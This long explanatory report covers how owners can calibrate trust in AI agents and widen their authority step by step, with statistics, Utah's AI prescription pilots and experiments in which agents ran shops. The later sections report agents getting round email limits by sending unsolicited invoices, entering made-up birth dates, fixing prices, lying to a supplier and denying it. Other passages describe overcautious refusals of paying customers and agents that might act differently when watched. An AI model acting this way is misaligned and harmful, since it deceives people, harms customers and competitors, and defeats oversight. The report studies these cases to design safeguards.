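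Besides calibration, Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation describes resolution and specificity as aspects of how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability, so an owner whose trust barely changes when an agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and times instead of the whole system. An owner with high specificity could trust the agent's labels but not its refunds, and trust it less in the week after the returns policy changes.

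*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people learn to ignore the system or switch it off. Good performance can lead to misuse. In one experiment the paper describes, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and they missed more of its failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. A supervisor may therefore be least attentive when an agent makes a mistake after months without one.

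Experience can also reduce trust when users see errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, with money at stake. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on human judgment, usually their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including some poor ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it forecast better than they did. People seem to forgive their own mistakes more easily than a model's. An owner might stop letting an agent handle refunds after one embarrassing decision, even if the owner used to make two a month.

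In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined what happens when the same system does several jobs. They had 240 people make 30 decisions each with what appeared to be a single AI, whose answers the researchers had written in advance. It checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants either accepted its answer or acted independently, and they reported how accurate they thought it was.

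The researchers compared these beliefs with Bayes' rule, which determines how much a rational person should change their mind after new evidence. Suppose someone expects accuracy *m* and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen *n* cases. After *k* more cases, of which *s* turn out right, their estimate should be

(*n* × *m* + *s*) / (*n* + *k*).

Suppose an owner expects 70% of refund decisions to be right and gives that expectation the weight of 10 cases. After seeing 18 correct decisions out of 20, the owner should raise the estimate to 25/30, or about 83%. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. At that rate, the owner would reach about 77% and keep checking more than the evidence warrants.

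Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of believed accuracy at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. If the agent's labeling raised the owner's estimate of its accuracy by 30 points, the owner's starting estimate for refund decisions in stage 4 would be 9 to 12 points higher. Labeling provides almost no evidence about refunds, so this carryover is a risk for a plan that begins with the easiest work.

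Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational choice. This fits their experiment, where accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next. With real agents, some carry-over is sensible, because a model that does badly at one job often has weaknesses that affect others.

Slow updating can be consistent with the sharp loss of trust that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because the experiments measured different things. Someone can lower their estimate of a model's accuracy only slightly and still refuse to use it, because a machine's mistake annoys them more than their own. One algorithm's poor performance can also make people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to research by Richardson and others cited by Biswas and colleagues. For example, a shop owner who has had trouble with one supplier's refund agent may turn down another supplier's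 good mail sorter.

### Programmers and shoppers

Most of the evidence from real use concerns programmers, who can test an agent's work before it reaches anyone. As Anthropic notes, trust may grow more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Shoppers need no expertise to see that a pair of shoes doesn't fit, but they find out only after the agent has spent the money.

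Survey results on whether shoppers would let AI buy for them vary widely with the question asked. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), published around the launch of Meta's Muse, reported a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents would outsource shopping to an agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history. About 72% would not share their card details. Yet in a survey by the agency Croud, 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026).

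One in ten consumers already trusts agents to complete purchases without approval, according to Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*. In the same research, 74% said they trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. If both figures are right, most of the people who profess such trust still want to approve purchases, so a general question about trust is a poor guide to the permissions people will grant.

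People who use AI for shopping often check its recommendations. Croud found that 39% of AI users compare them with four or more other sources before buying. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026) reported in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* that most consumers verify recommendations, especially for expensive or health-related purchases. Shoppers also doubt that agents act in their interest, according to a study by the agency Horizon Media described in MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026). The study warns that a bad automated purchase can damage loyalty to the brand involved, which Horizon Media calls a "trust tax". A shop could therefore lose a customer because the customer's own agent made a mistake.

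The 10% of consumers who would skip approval and the 40% of experienced programmers' sessions that did aren't directly comparable, because one figure counts people's answers and the other counts sessions. The surveys also differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't show whether consumers' trust is rising. More than half of the *Vogue Business* respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so their answers mostly describe expectations. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who were generally inclined to trust automation expected more of the AI before seeing it do anything.

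People may also delegate more than they say they do. Earlier research suggested that people keep consequential work for themselves, but Anthropic reports that a Stanford laboratory studying Claude conversations found people bringing it high-stakes work more often than expected. Asking Claude for help with an important decision is still different from letting an agent carry it out. Programmers, too, might have given cautious answers if surveyed before their first session. Nobody has yet published a consumer equivalent of the Claude Code curve, showing how much the same shoppers let an agent spend in their first month and their sixth.

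### What a study of calibration would need

To show that people's trust in an agent comes to match its reliability, a study would have to measure both for the same people over time. Anthropic's February study measured how much people relied on the agent, but not how reliable it was for each of them. Biswas and colleagues measured both, but only for 30 decisions with a scripted AI.

Suppose researchers followed 500 small shops for six months. Each month, they would record how much each owner trusted the agent with each kind of task and what share of its actions the owner let through unchecked. Independent graders would judge a random sample of the actions, including ones the owner had approved. Calibrated owners would check less where the agent had become more reliable and more where it had become less reliable. If a model update cut the accuracy of refund decisions from 98% to 90%, a calibrated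 owner would soon start reading them again, while an owner acting out of habit would continue to leave them unread.

The researchers would need the agents' reliability to fall as well as rise, because if agents only improve, growing trust and growing carelessness look the same. They could randomly assign some shops a weaker model for certain tasks, with the owners' consent and a cap on losses. They would also need to keep tracking owners who gave up on the agent, ask them why they did, and record every change to the product's default settings.

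Grading takes the most work. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 98% accuracy, researchers would need roughly 600 graded actions from each period, more than most owners would ever check. Researchers could pool similar shops, but would then learn less about any one owner. Anthropic can already link Claude Code sessions over time, but privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading them, so a model has to judge them. An independent measure of reliability would require some users to agree to let people inspect their agents' work.

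## Deciding when to widen the delegation

The shop's owner can work out in advance how long a clean record the next stage requires. The owner then has to ask whether the agent earned that record under the conditions it will face there. This is a better basis for widening a delegation than the reasons people often act on, which are that the agent has started to feel reliable or that they are tired of checking it.

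### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the owner has read 100 drafts without finding a serious mistake. If the agent makes one with probability *p* in each case, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The owner knows *n* and wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

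(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing *n* cases in a row without a failure would be less than one in twenty.

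| Clean cases | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time to collect at 100 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 day |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 month |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 months |

An agent with a 3% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean drafts, which is why 3% is the upper bound. An owner who began by expecting 98% of drafts to be sound, and gave that expectation the weight of 50 cases, would have a best guess of about 0.7% after the same record. Once mistakes reach customers, the bound is usually more useful than the best guess.

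The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the owner would have noticed any failure. If a courier's van breaks down and sixty customers ask about it, the sixty drafts are closer to one case than to sixty. Inattention is a bigger problem. If the owner catches only a share *d* of the mistakes, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate 100 clean approvals would show only that the failure rate was below about 22%.

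Restarting the count after each mistake also makes a clean record misleading, because any agent will eventually produce one. Suppose the owner plans to widen the delegation after 100 good drafts in a row. An agent that gets 2% of cases wrong will reach 100 in a row after about 330 drafts on average, which takes the shop less than four days. The owner should instead fix the number of cases beforehand and include every failure in the count.

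A record with a failure is still useful, but it has to be longer. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two. To show that the rate is below 0.6%, the owner needs 500 drafts if none has a serious mistake, about 790 if one does, or about 1,050 if two do.

### How long a record the next stage needs

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that work within audited limits. Its example, a customer service agent that drafts an email and waits for a person to approve it, is close to the shop's. Under the framework, progress between stages should depend on demonstrated reliability "rather than assumptions of readiness", but the paper gives no numerical thresholds for the stages, and the example is an illustration, not a test.

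The earlier rule for asking or acting can supply a threshold. Checking an action is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *d* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of checking. So the owner can stop reading every draft once *p* × *d* is below *c*/*L*. A clean record of *n* drafts shows that *p* × *d*, the rate of mistakes the owner would catch, is below 3/*n*. Putting the two together, the owner needs

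*n* ≥ 3 × *L* / *c*.

If reading a draft costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $5, 30 drafts without a mistake are enough to widen the delegation. If a mistake costs $40, the owner needs 240 such drafts, and if it costs $500, the owner needs 3,000. Reading 240 drafts costs $120, which the owner gets back in saved reading time over the next 240 emails, minus the cost of any mistakes the agent makes in them.

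The formula no longer includes *d*, the owner's attentiveness. An owner who misses most mistakes will see a clean record even from a poor agent, and that record shows only that this owner's reading isn't worth the effort. To learn whether the agent is safe, the owner also has to measure *d*, for instance by having someone plant faulty drafts.

The formula, like the rule behind it, works poorly for rare, ruinous losses. For a mistake that would cost $20,000, it requires 120,000 clean cases, which is more than three years of the shop's mail, so a permission or a backup is still better protection.

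### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot in Utah applies staged widening where the stakes are much higher. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance and doesn't handle severe acne.

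For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports at least weekly reviews in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third.

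The company also published its criteria for moving to the next stage. Physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

By the rule of three, the true rate of serious adverse events could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without one, or 0.6% after 500. Neither rate would be reassuring for an unfamiliar drug. The plan is reasonable because the company chose acne treatments, which doctors have used for decades, so the evidence for their safety comes mostly from outside the pilot. The pilot mainly tests whether the AI picks the right patients for these treatments, and 100 cases are a better test of that than of the drugs' safety.

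The 95% requirement is also looser than it sounds, because an AI with a lower long-run agreement rate could pass by luck in a sample of 100. If physicians would agree with an AI 93% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At a long-run rate of 90%, the chance would be about 6%. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's statement that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A long-run rate that high would make a pass likely but not certain.

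Whether an AI meets an agreement threshold also depends on whose agreement counts. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review a case agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That system would fail a 95% requirement if only the first physician's agreement counted, but pass if either physician's agreement were enough. The acne pilot also has to decide whose agreement counts, because it uses two physicians per case in its first stage. If each agreed with the AI 96% of the time, independently of the other, both would agree in about 92% of cases and at least one in 99.8%.

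The third stage has the weakest protection against a fault that appears late. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week, a number chosen here for illustration, and 1% of the prescriptions are wrong. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%.

It would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the pilot twelve months, and the first two stages take at least twelve weeks, so those 15 weeks would be more than a third of the time remaining. At 500 prescriptions a week, the AI would issue about 75 wrong ones over the 15 weeks.

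A sample of 20 is much better at catching a large rise in errors. If a bad update made 10% of prescriptions wrong, a week's sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time. A percentage sample also becomes more informative as the service grows. At 10%, the sample would grow from 20 cases a month to 200 if monthly prescriptions rose from 200 to 2,000, and the larger sample would reveal a 1% fault in a given month 87% of the time. ABC News reports that a physician also reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should catch faults that patients can feel but not an ineffective cream.

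### One activity at a time

Medical schools had to decide when to widen delegation long before anyone delegated tasks to AI agents. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, notes that authority to prescribe has until now required years of education, supervised training, standardized tests and a license. Within that training, supervisors still have to decide what a particular junior doctor may do without them on a given shift.

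Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that supervisors make this decision separately for each "entrustable professional activity". This is a unit of work, such as admitting a patient or handing one over to the next shift, that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee who has shown competence in it. For each activity, the trainee first only watches, then acts with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor within reach, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee may work alone on one activity while still only watching another.

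The approach replaces a general question (is this a good doctor?) with one that a supervisor can answer from observation. Besides technical skill, educators who use it assess whether a trainee is honest about mistakes and asks for help at the right moment, because a supervisor who leaves the room relies on both. The shop's owner could look for the same thing by counting how often the agent flagged a message it couldn't handle, and how often it sent the owner a confident draft when it should have flagged the message.

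Utah's renewal pilot has a similar structure. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can process that category independently. If the doctors found no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that category would be 1.2%. Counting renewals across all categories together would make the threshold much easier to reach, but could hide a category with almost no reviewed cases.

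Splitting the record by kind of message leaves less evidence about each kind. If the owner divides 500 clean drafts equally among ten kinds, the bound for each rises from 0.6% to 6%. Common questions soon accumulate enough cases anyway. But a message about an allergic reaction to a glaze might come in once a year, so the agent will never build up a record on such messages, and the owner should keep answering them.

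The comparison with doctors fails in one important respect, because a supervisor who signs off a trainee on handovers relies on more than the trainee's record. The trainee has also passed exams, could lose a license and has a reputation to protect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that such professional duties and incentives are much of what makes it tolerable to trust employees, and that software has no straightforward equivalent. Supervisors therefore have to rely more on an agent's record than on a trainee's.

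### Tying authority to current evidence

Unlike a human trainee, an agent may be running on a new model a few days after it passes a test. The same paper therefore proposes that an agent's authority should depend on evidence that is still valid and that applies to the present situation. It treats these as separate conditions. A record of 500 drafts from November may be accurate but not apply in January, after the shop has changed its returns policy.

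An agent's authority shrinks when the evidence supporting it stops counting, even if nobody has edited a permission. New evidence can increase it again, but never past a ceiling set by the person who delegated the work. Each change in authority gets a new version number, which the software checks when the agent acts. In the paper's example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42, so the software rejects the order.

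The proposal's tests used scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. They show that the mechanism can work in one program, but according to the paper, it doesn't guarantee protection against harmful behavior in other fields. Deciding which evidence a change has undermined also still takes judgment. But a small shop can use the central idea with a sheet of paper. The owner lists what the record depends on, such as the model version, instructions, tools and returns policy, and treats the record as out of date when any of them changes.

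Zhu and Cai reach a similar conclusion from research on how agents perform. They argue that any result reflects the combination of the model, the harness, the environment and the user. They report that redesigning the commands and feedback a coding agent received could change how well it did even when the model stayed the same. An update to the shop's email software could therefore reduce the value of the agent's record as evidence as much as a new model would.

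Suppliers have reasons to make such changes quietly. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep" in Utah's renewal pilot, according to TechTarget. Once an organization has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the tool first received. The state's agreement with Nolla Health partly addresses this problem by limiting the company to the services in its written proposal and requiring every party to sign any amendment. Whether a new model would need an amendment depends on how specifically the proposal describes the current one.

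Even a well-meant improvement to a system can make its track record less relevant. In the renewal pilot, the AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions and passed them to a physician, and physicians thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of those cases. Fierce Healthcare quotes one of Doctronic's founders as saying that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may be a good idea, but the 91% agreement rate describes renewals that the system approved before any such change. The newly approved cases would be ones that previously went to a physician, so they are likely to be harder.

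The owner can gather evidence about a new version before it sends anything by having it answer a few hundred saved messages. If it makes no serious mistakes in 300, the bound on its rate of serious mistakes is 1% for messages of that kind. Most of the answers will resemble ones the owner approved before, so checking them should take less than a minute each. The owner should include every message that an earlier version got wrong, since a random selection might contain none of them.

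### Different cases, longer tasks and higher stakes

An agent's record can also become a poor guide to its future error rate when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 0.5% of delivery questions and 8% of questions about returns. In November, 95% of the mail is about deliveries and the rest is about returns, so the overall error rate is about 0.9%. In January, when people send back unwanted gifts, returns make up 40% of the mail and the rate rises to 3.5%. The agent was equally poor at returns in both months, but an owner who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that it had deteriorated.

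The chance of an error grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error about 90% of the time (0.995<sup>20</sup>), but a 400-step task only about 13% of the time (0.995<sup>400</sup>). To complete 400 steps with 90% reliability, it would need to get 99.97% of steps right, and the owner would need to see more than 11,000 steps without an error to confirm that rate.

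This calculation assumes that any error ruins the task and that errors are independent. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than 13%. One that misreads the returns policy at the first step may do worse, because every later step builds on that mistake. The safest evidence about long tasks is a record of whole tasks, each attempted several times. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a benchmark of service tasks, in which agents that sometimes completed a task were much less likely to complete it on every attempt.

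Raising the stakes increases the loss from each mistake and can also change who writes in. While the agent only drafts replies, nobody gains much by fooling it. Once it can pay refunds, dishonest customers have a reason to test which stories work, and may share the ones that do. A thousand error-free drafts to honest customers provide little evidence of how the agent will handle dishonest ones. Before stage 4, the owner could ask a few friends to try to trick the agent into refunding test orders, and count those attempts separately from the ordinary mail.

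An agent may also behave differently when there are signs that someone is checking its work. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced pollution only when it detected an official emissions test, so years of clean results didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road. A language model could respond to similar cues even if no one programmed it to. If the shop's instructions at stage 2 mention that the owner reads every draft, the agent may take more care than it will later, or less, because it relies on the owner to catch its mistakes.

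The owner can remove the most obvious cue by giving the agent the same instructions and tool before and after the change. The instructions can say at both stages that the owner may review messages before or after customers receive them. The agent can submit each finished reply through the same tool, and the software behind it either holds the reply for the owner or sends it. The agent then has less evidence of which stage it is in, though it may still infer from a customer's next message whether the last reply arrived. More clean drafts wouldn't show whether the agent behaves the same way when its replies go out without prior review, because the rule of three assumes that it does.

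### Starting small with a partner who might cheat

Most of the failures so far have been mistakes. Economists have studied another reason to start with small stakes, the possibility that a partner intends to cheat. Joel Watson modeled such partnerships in two papers on "starting small", published in 1999 and 2002. In his models, neither partner knows whether the other prefers lasting cooperation or a one-time gain from betrayal. The stakes can change over time, and a betrayal ends the relationship.

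Watson found that two partners who both want to cooperate can do so even if each is very suspicious at first, as long as the stakes start low enough and rise gradually. An early betrayal then does little harm, and each period without one makes both partners more confident. For the same reason, an employer might let a new bookkeeper handle petty cash before payroll.

The result depends on a cheat having some reason to act early. As a simplified example, suppose a dishonest partner can take $50 today or wait for the next stage and take $500. If there is a 50% chance that the relationship will end before then, waiting is worth $250 on average, so the partner behaves well and waits. The partner would take the money today only if the amount available at the next stage were less than $100. A steep increase in the stakes therefore gives a dishonest partner reason to behave well until the increase,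 which makes a clean record up to that point weak evidence of honesty.

The model also assumes that partners have settled motives, know what they are, and weigh a gain today against a gain later. People often fit this description fairly well. An agent that gives a customer the wrong delivery date usually doesn't fit it, because it gains nothing from the mistake and would make the same one whatever the stakes. Small stakes are an excellent test for errors of this kind, and a better test than they are for people, because an incompetent agent has no reason to hide its incompetence until later.

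If an agent had goals that conflicted with its owner's, it would be a harder case than Watson's. It might be willing to wait, and the threat of ending the relationship might not deter it, so no number of honest $50 refunds could rule out a dishonest $5,000 one. Starting small would still limit the loss at each stage to what the agent could reach then, which is a reason to keep the steps small and the caps in place even after a long clean record.

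### A written rule for the shop

The owner should write the rule before collecting the record, when there are no results yet that the owner might be tempted to explain away. The owner is not the ideal judge of whether the agent has passed, because widening the delegation would save the owner time every day, and the agent's supplier has even more to gain.

Utah's experience suggests bringing in the second opinion early. In an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board called for the suspension of the renewal pilot, having learned about the partnership only after the system was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state then set up a joint working group with the board. For the acne pilot, Nolla Health worked with the board before the launch, and the company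 can't move to the next stage on its own.

The rule below covers only answers to messages asking "Where is my parcel?", which make up 25 of the shop's 100 daily messages. The owner estimates a serious mistake would cost $80 in lost business. With that estimate, the formula gives 480 as the required number of clean drafts, rounded up to 500 in the rule.

| Part | Rule for moving from drafting to sending |
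|---|---|
| What changes | The agent may send answers to "Where is my parcel?" without review; all other replies remain drafts |
| Record | 500 consecutive drafts of this kind, over at least three weeks, with the same model, instructions, tools and delivery terms |
| Serious mistake | A wrong delivery date, a promise of money, another customer's details, or a failure to pass on a message that mentions an injury or a lawyer |
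| Pass mark | No serious mistakes in 500 drafts, or one in 790; if the owner changes the instructions after a mistake, a new record begins |
| Attention check | A second person slips 20 faulty drafts in among the real ones, and the owner catches at least 18; these don't count towards the 500 |
| After the change | The owner reads ten sent replies a day, picked at random |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the model, instructions, tools or delivery terms change |
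| Sign-off | The owner and the second person both sign and date the decision, and note the model version; the supplier may provide information but has no vote |

If the owner catches 90% of the planted faults, 500 clean drafts put the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes at about 0.67%, or about one every six days at 25 messages a day. Reading a daily sample of ten messages takes the owner ten minutes instead of 25 and gives roughly an even chance each week of spotting a fault that occurs in 1% of messages. A serious mistake in the sample would trigger the separate rules for narrowing the delegation.

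The best second person to approve wider delegation is whoever hears from unhappy customers, such as the employee who answers the phone. That employee should count the mistakes in the saved drafts without relying on the owner's tally, and should be free to refuse. An owner who works alone could ask the shop's bookkeeper, who can check the count in an hour and has nothing to gain from the result.

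## What agents have done with open-ended goals

The shop's owner can't learn much from stage 4 about how an agent would handle stage 5, but can learn something from other people's experiments. Since 2025, researchers have given agents money, tools and a goal such as making a profit, and recorded what the agents did. The agents have become much better at the work, though most of the real businesses they ran have lost money. In 2026, agents taking security tests broke into outside organizations' computer systems.

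### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets and a tablet for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. People at Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

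The shop lost money over about a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days.

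Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, and that the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

The second phase went better. It used newer models and better tools, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). The stock software now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the agent had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes, although it raised prices and lengthened waits.

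A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. To stop an agent from selling at a loss, an owner would do better to have the checkout software reject any price below cost.

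Claudius also remained easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee mentioned the law. It offered another employee a job guarding the shop for $10 an hour, although that was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. The agent couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before any money was spent. But the onion contract wasn't a purchase, and only the employee's warning prevented it. A rule to ask before making any new kind of agreement would have covered it.

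### A store and a café

Andon Labs later gave agents far more to manage. NDTV's *Andon Market* reported that an agent called Luna received a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and a credit card for Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April 2026. Luna also hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone.

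That protection mattered in August, when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The dismissal may have been fair, but an agent that loses track of its own rules could easily treat two workers differently. By September, the store had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

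In Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent called Mona has run a café since mid-April with a budget of $21,000. It was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers competently, but also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. According to Andon Labs, the agent lost track of its earlier orders because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

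By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000, some of it on setup, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Setup costs can't explain the results six months later. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. The budget limited how much the agent could waste but didn't make its individual orders more sensible. Ordering software that displayed past purchases and refused orders for more than a month's supply would have prevented the glove order.

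### Start-ups with a few hundred dollars

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave them less guidance. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Almost all of them spent most of the time idle.

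The agent based on Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of computer code. When its email services stopped it from sending more messages, it switched to invoices, because the payment company would email those itself. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. An agent based on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses, sent unwanted advertisements, and also sent invoices when it reached its email limit. After recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices.

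The email limits restricted only one channel, but people objected to any contact from a stranger. A rule against contacting anyone who hadn't written first, enforced in every tool, would have prevented both the spam and the invoices. The shop's cap of 150 emails a day has the same weakness, but the shop makes up for it by also prohibiting emails to anyone except existing correspondents.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three of the strongest public models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The models were not allowed to contact strangers. Other rules included easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

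| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first mainly because it spent little. It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every model in the table, so profit over three days is a poor measure of whether an agent can build a business.

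Claude Fable 5.2 may have been closer to success than its loss suggests. All the sales came from online ads, and it turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfill, that additional $940 or so would have covered nearly all of the $1,013 its five businesses lost.

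The models also differed in how they handled small obstacles. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Neon needed the least help of the three, so an owner who judged agents only by how rarely they asked for help would have preferred it.

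### Simulated businesses

Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. On a September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

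These profits are consistent with the losses in the real businesses. The simulation lasts a year, which is long enough to recover early costs, and it supplies customers, whose purchases depend on things like the weather and the price. The real start-ups had to find customers first, and most of them failed to. A shop owner whose customers already write in is in some ways closer to the simulation than the start-ups were.

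The simulations have also produced more serious misconduct. Futurism reported in February 2026 that, in a version where several agents run competing machines, Claude organized a price-fixing cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics, so newer models don't always behave better.

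The agents also broke deals with each other. In an August test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 state that only the agent's final bank balance counts. A human manager would assume that competition law still applied. The agents may also have suspected that no real person could be hurt, and a simulation can't show whether they would fix prices in a real market. But Anthropic notes that Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical before finding reasons to do it, so ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. An owner can prevent price-fixing without relying on the agent's ethics by making it impossible for the agent to write to competitors.

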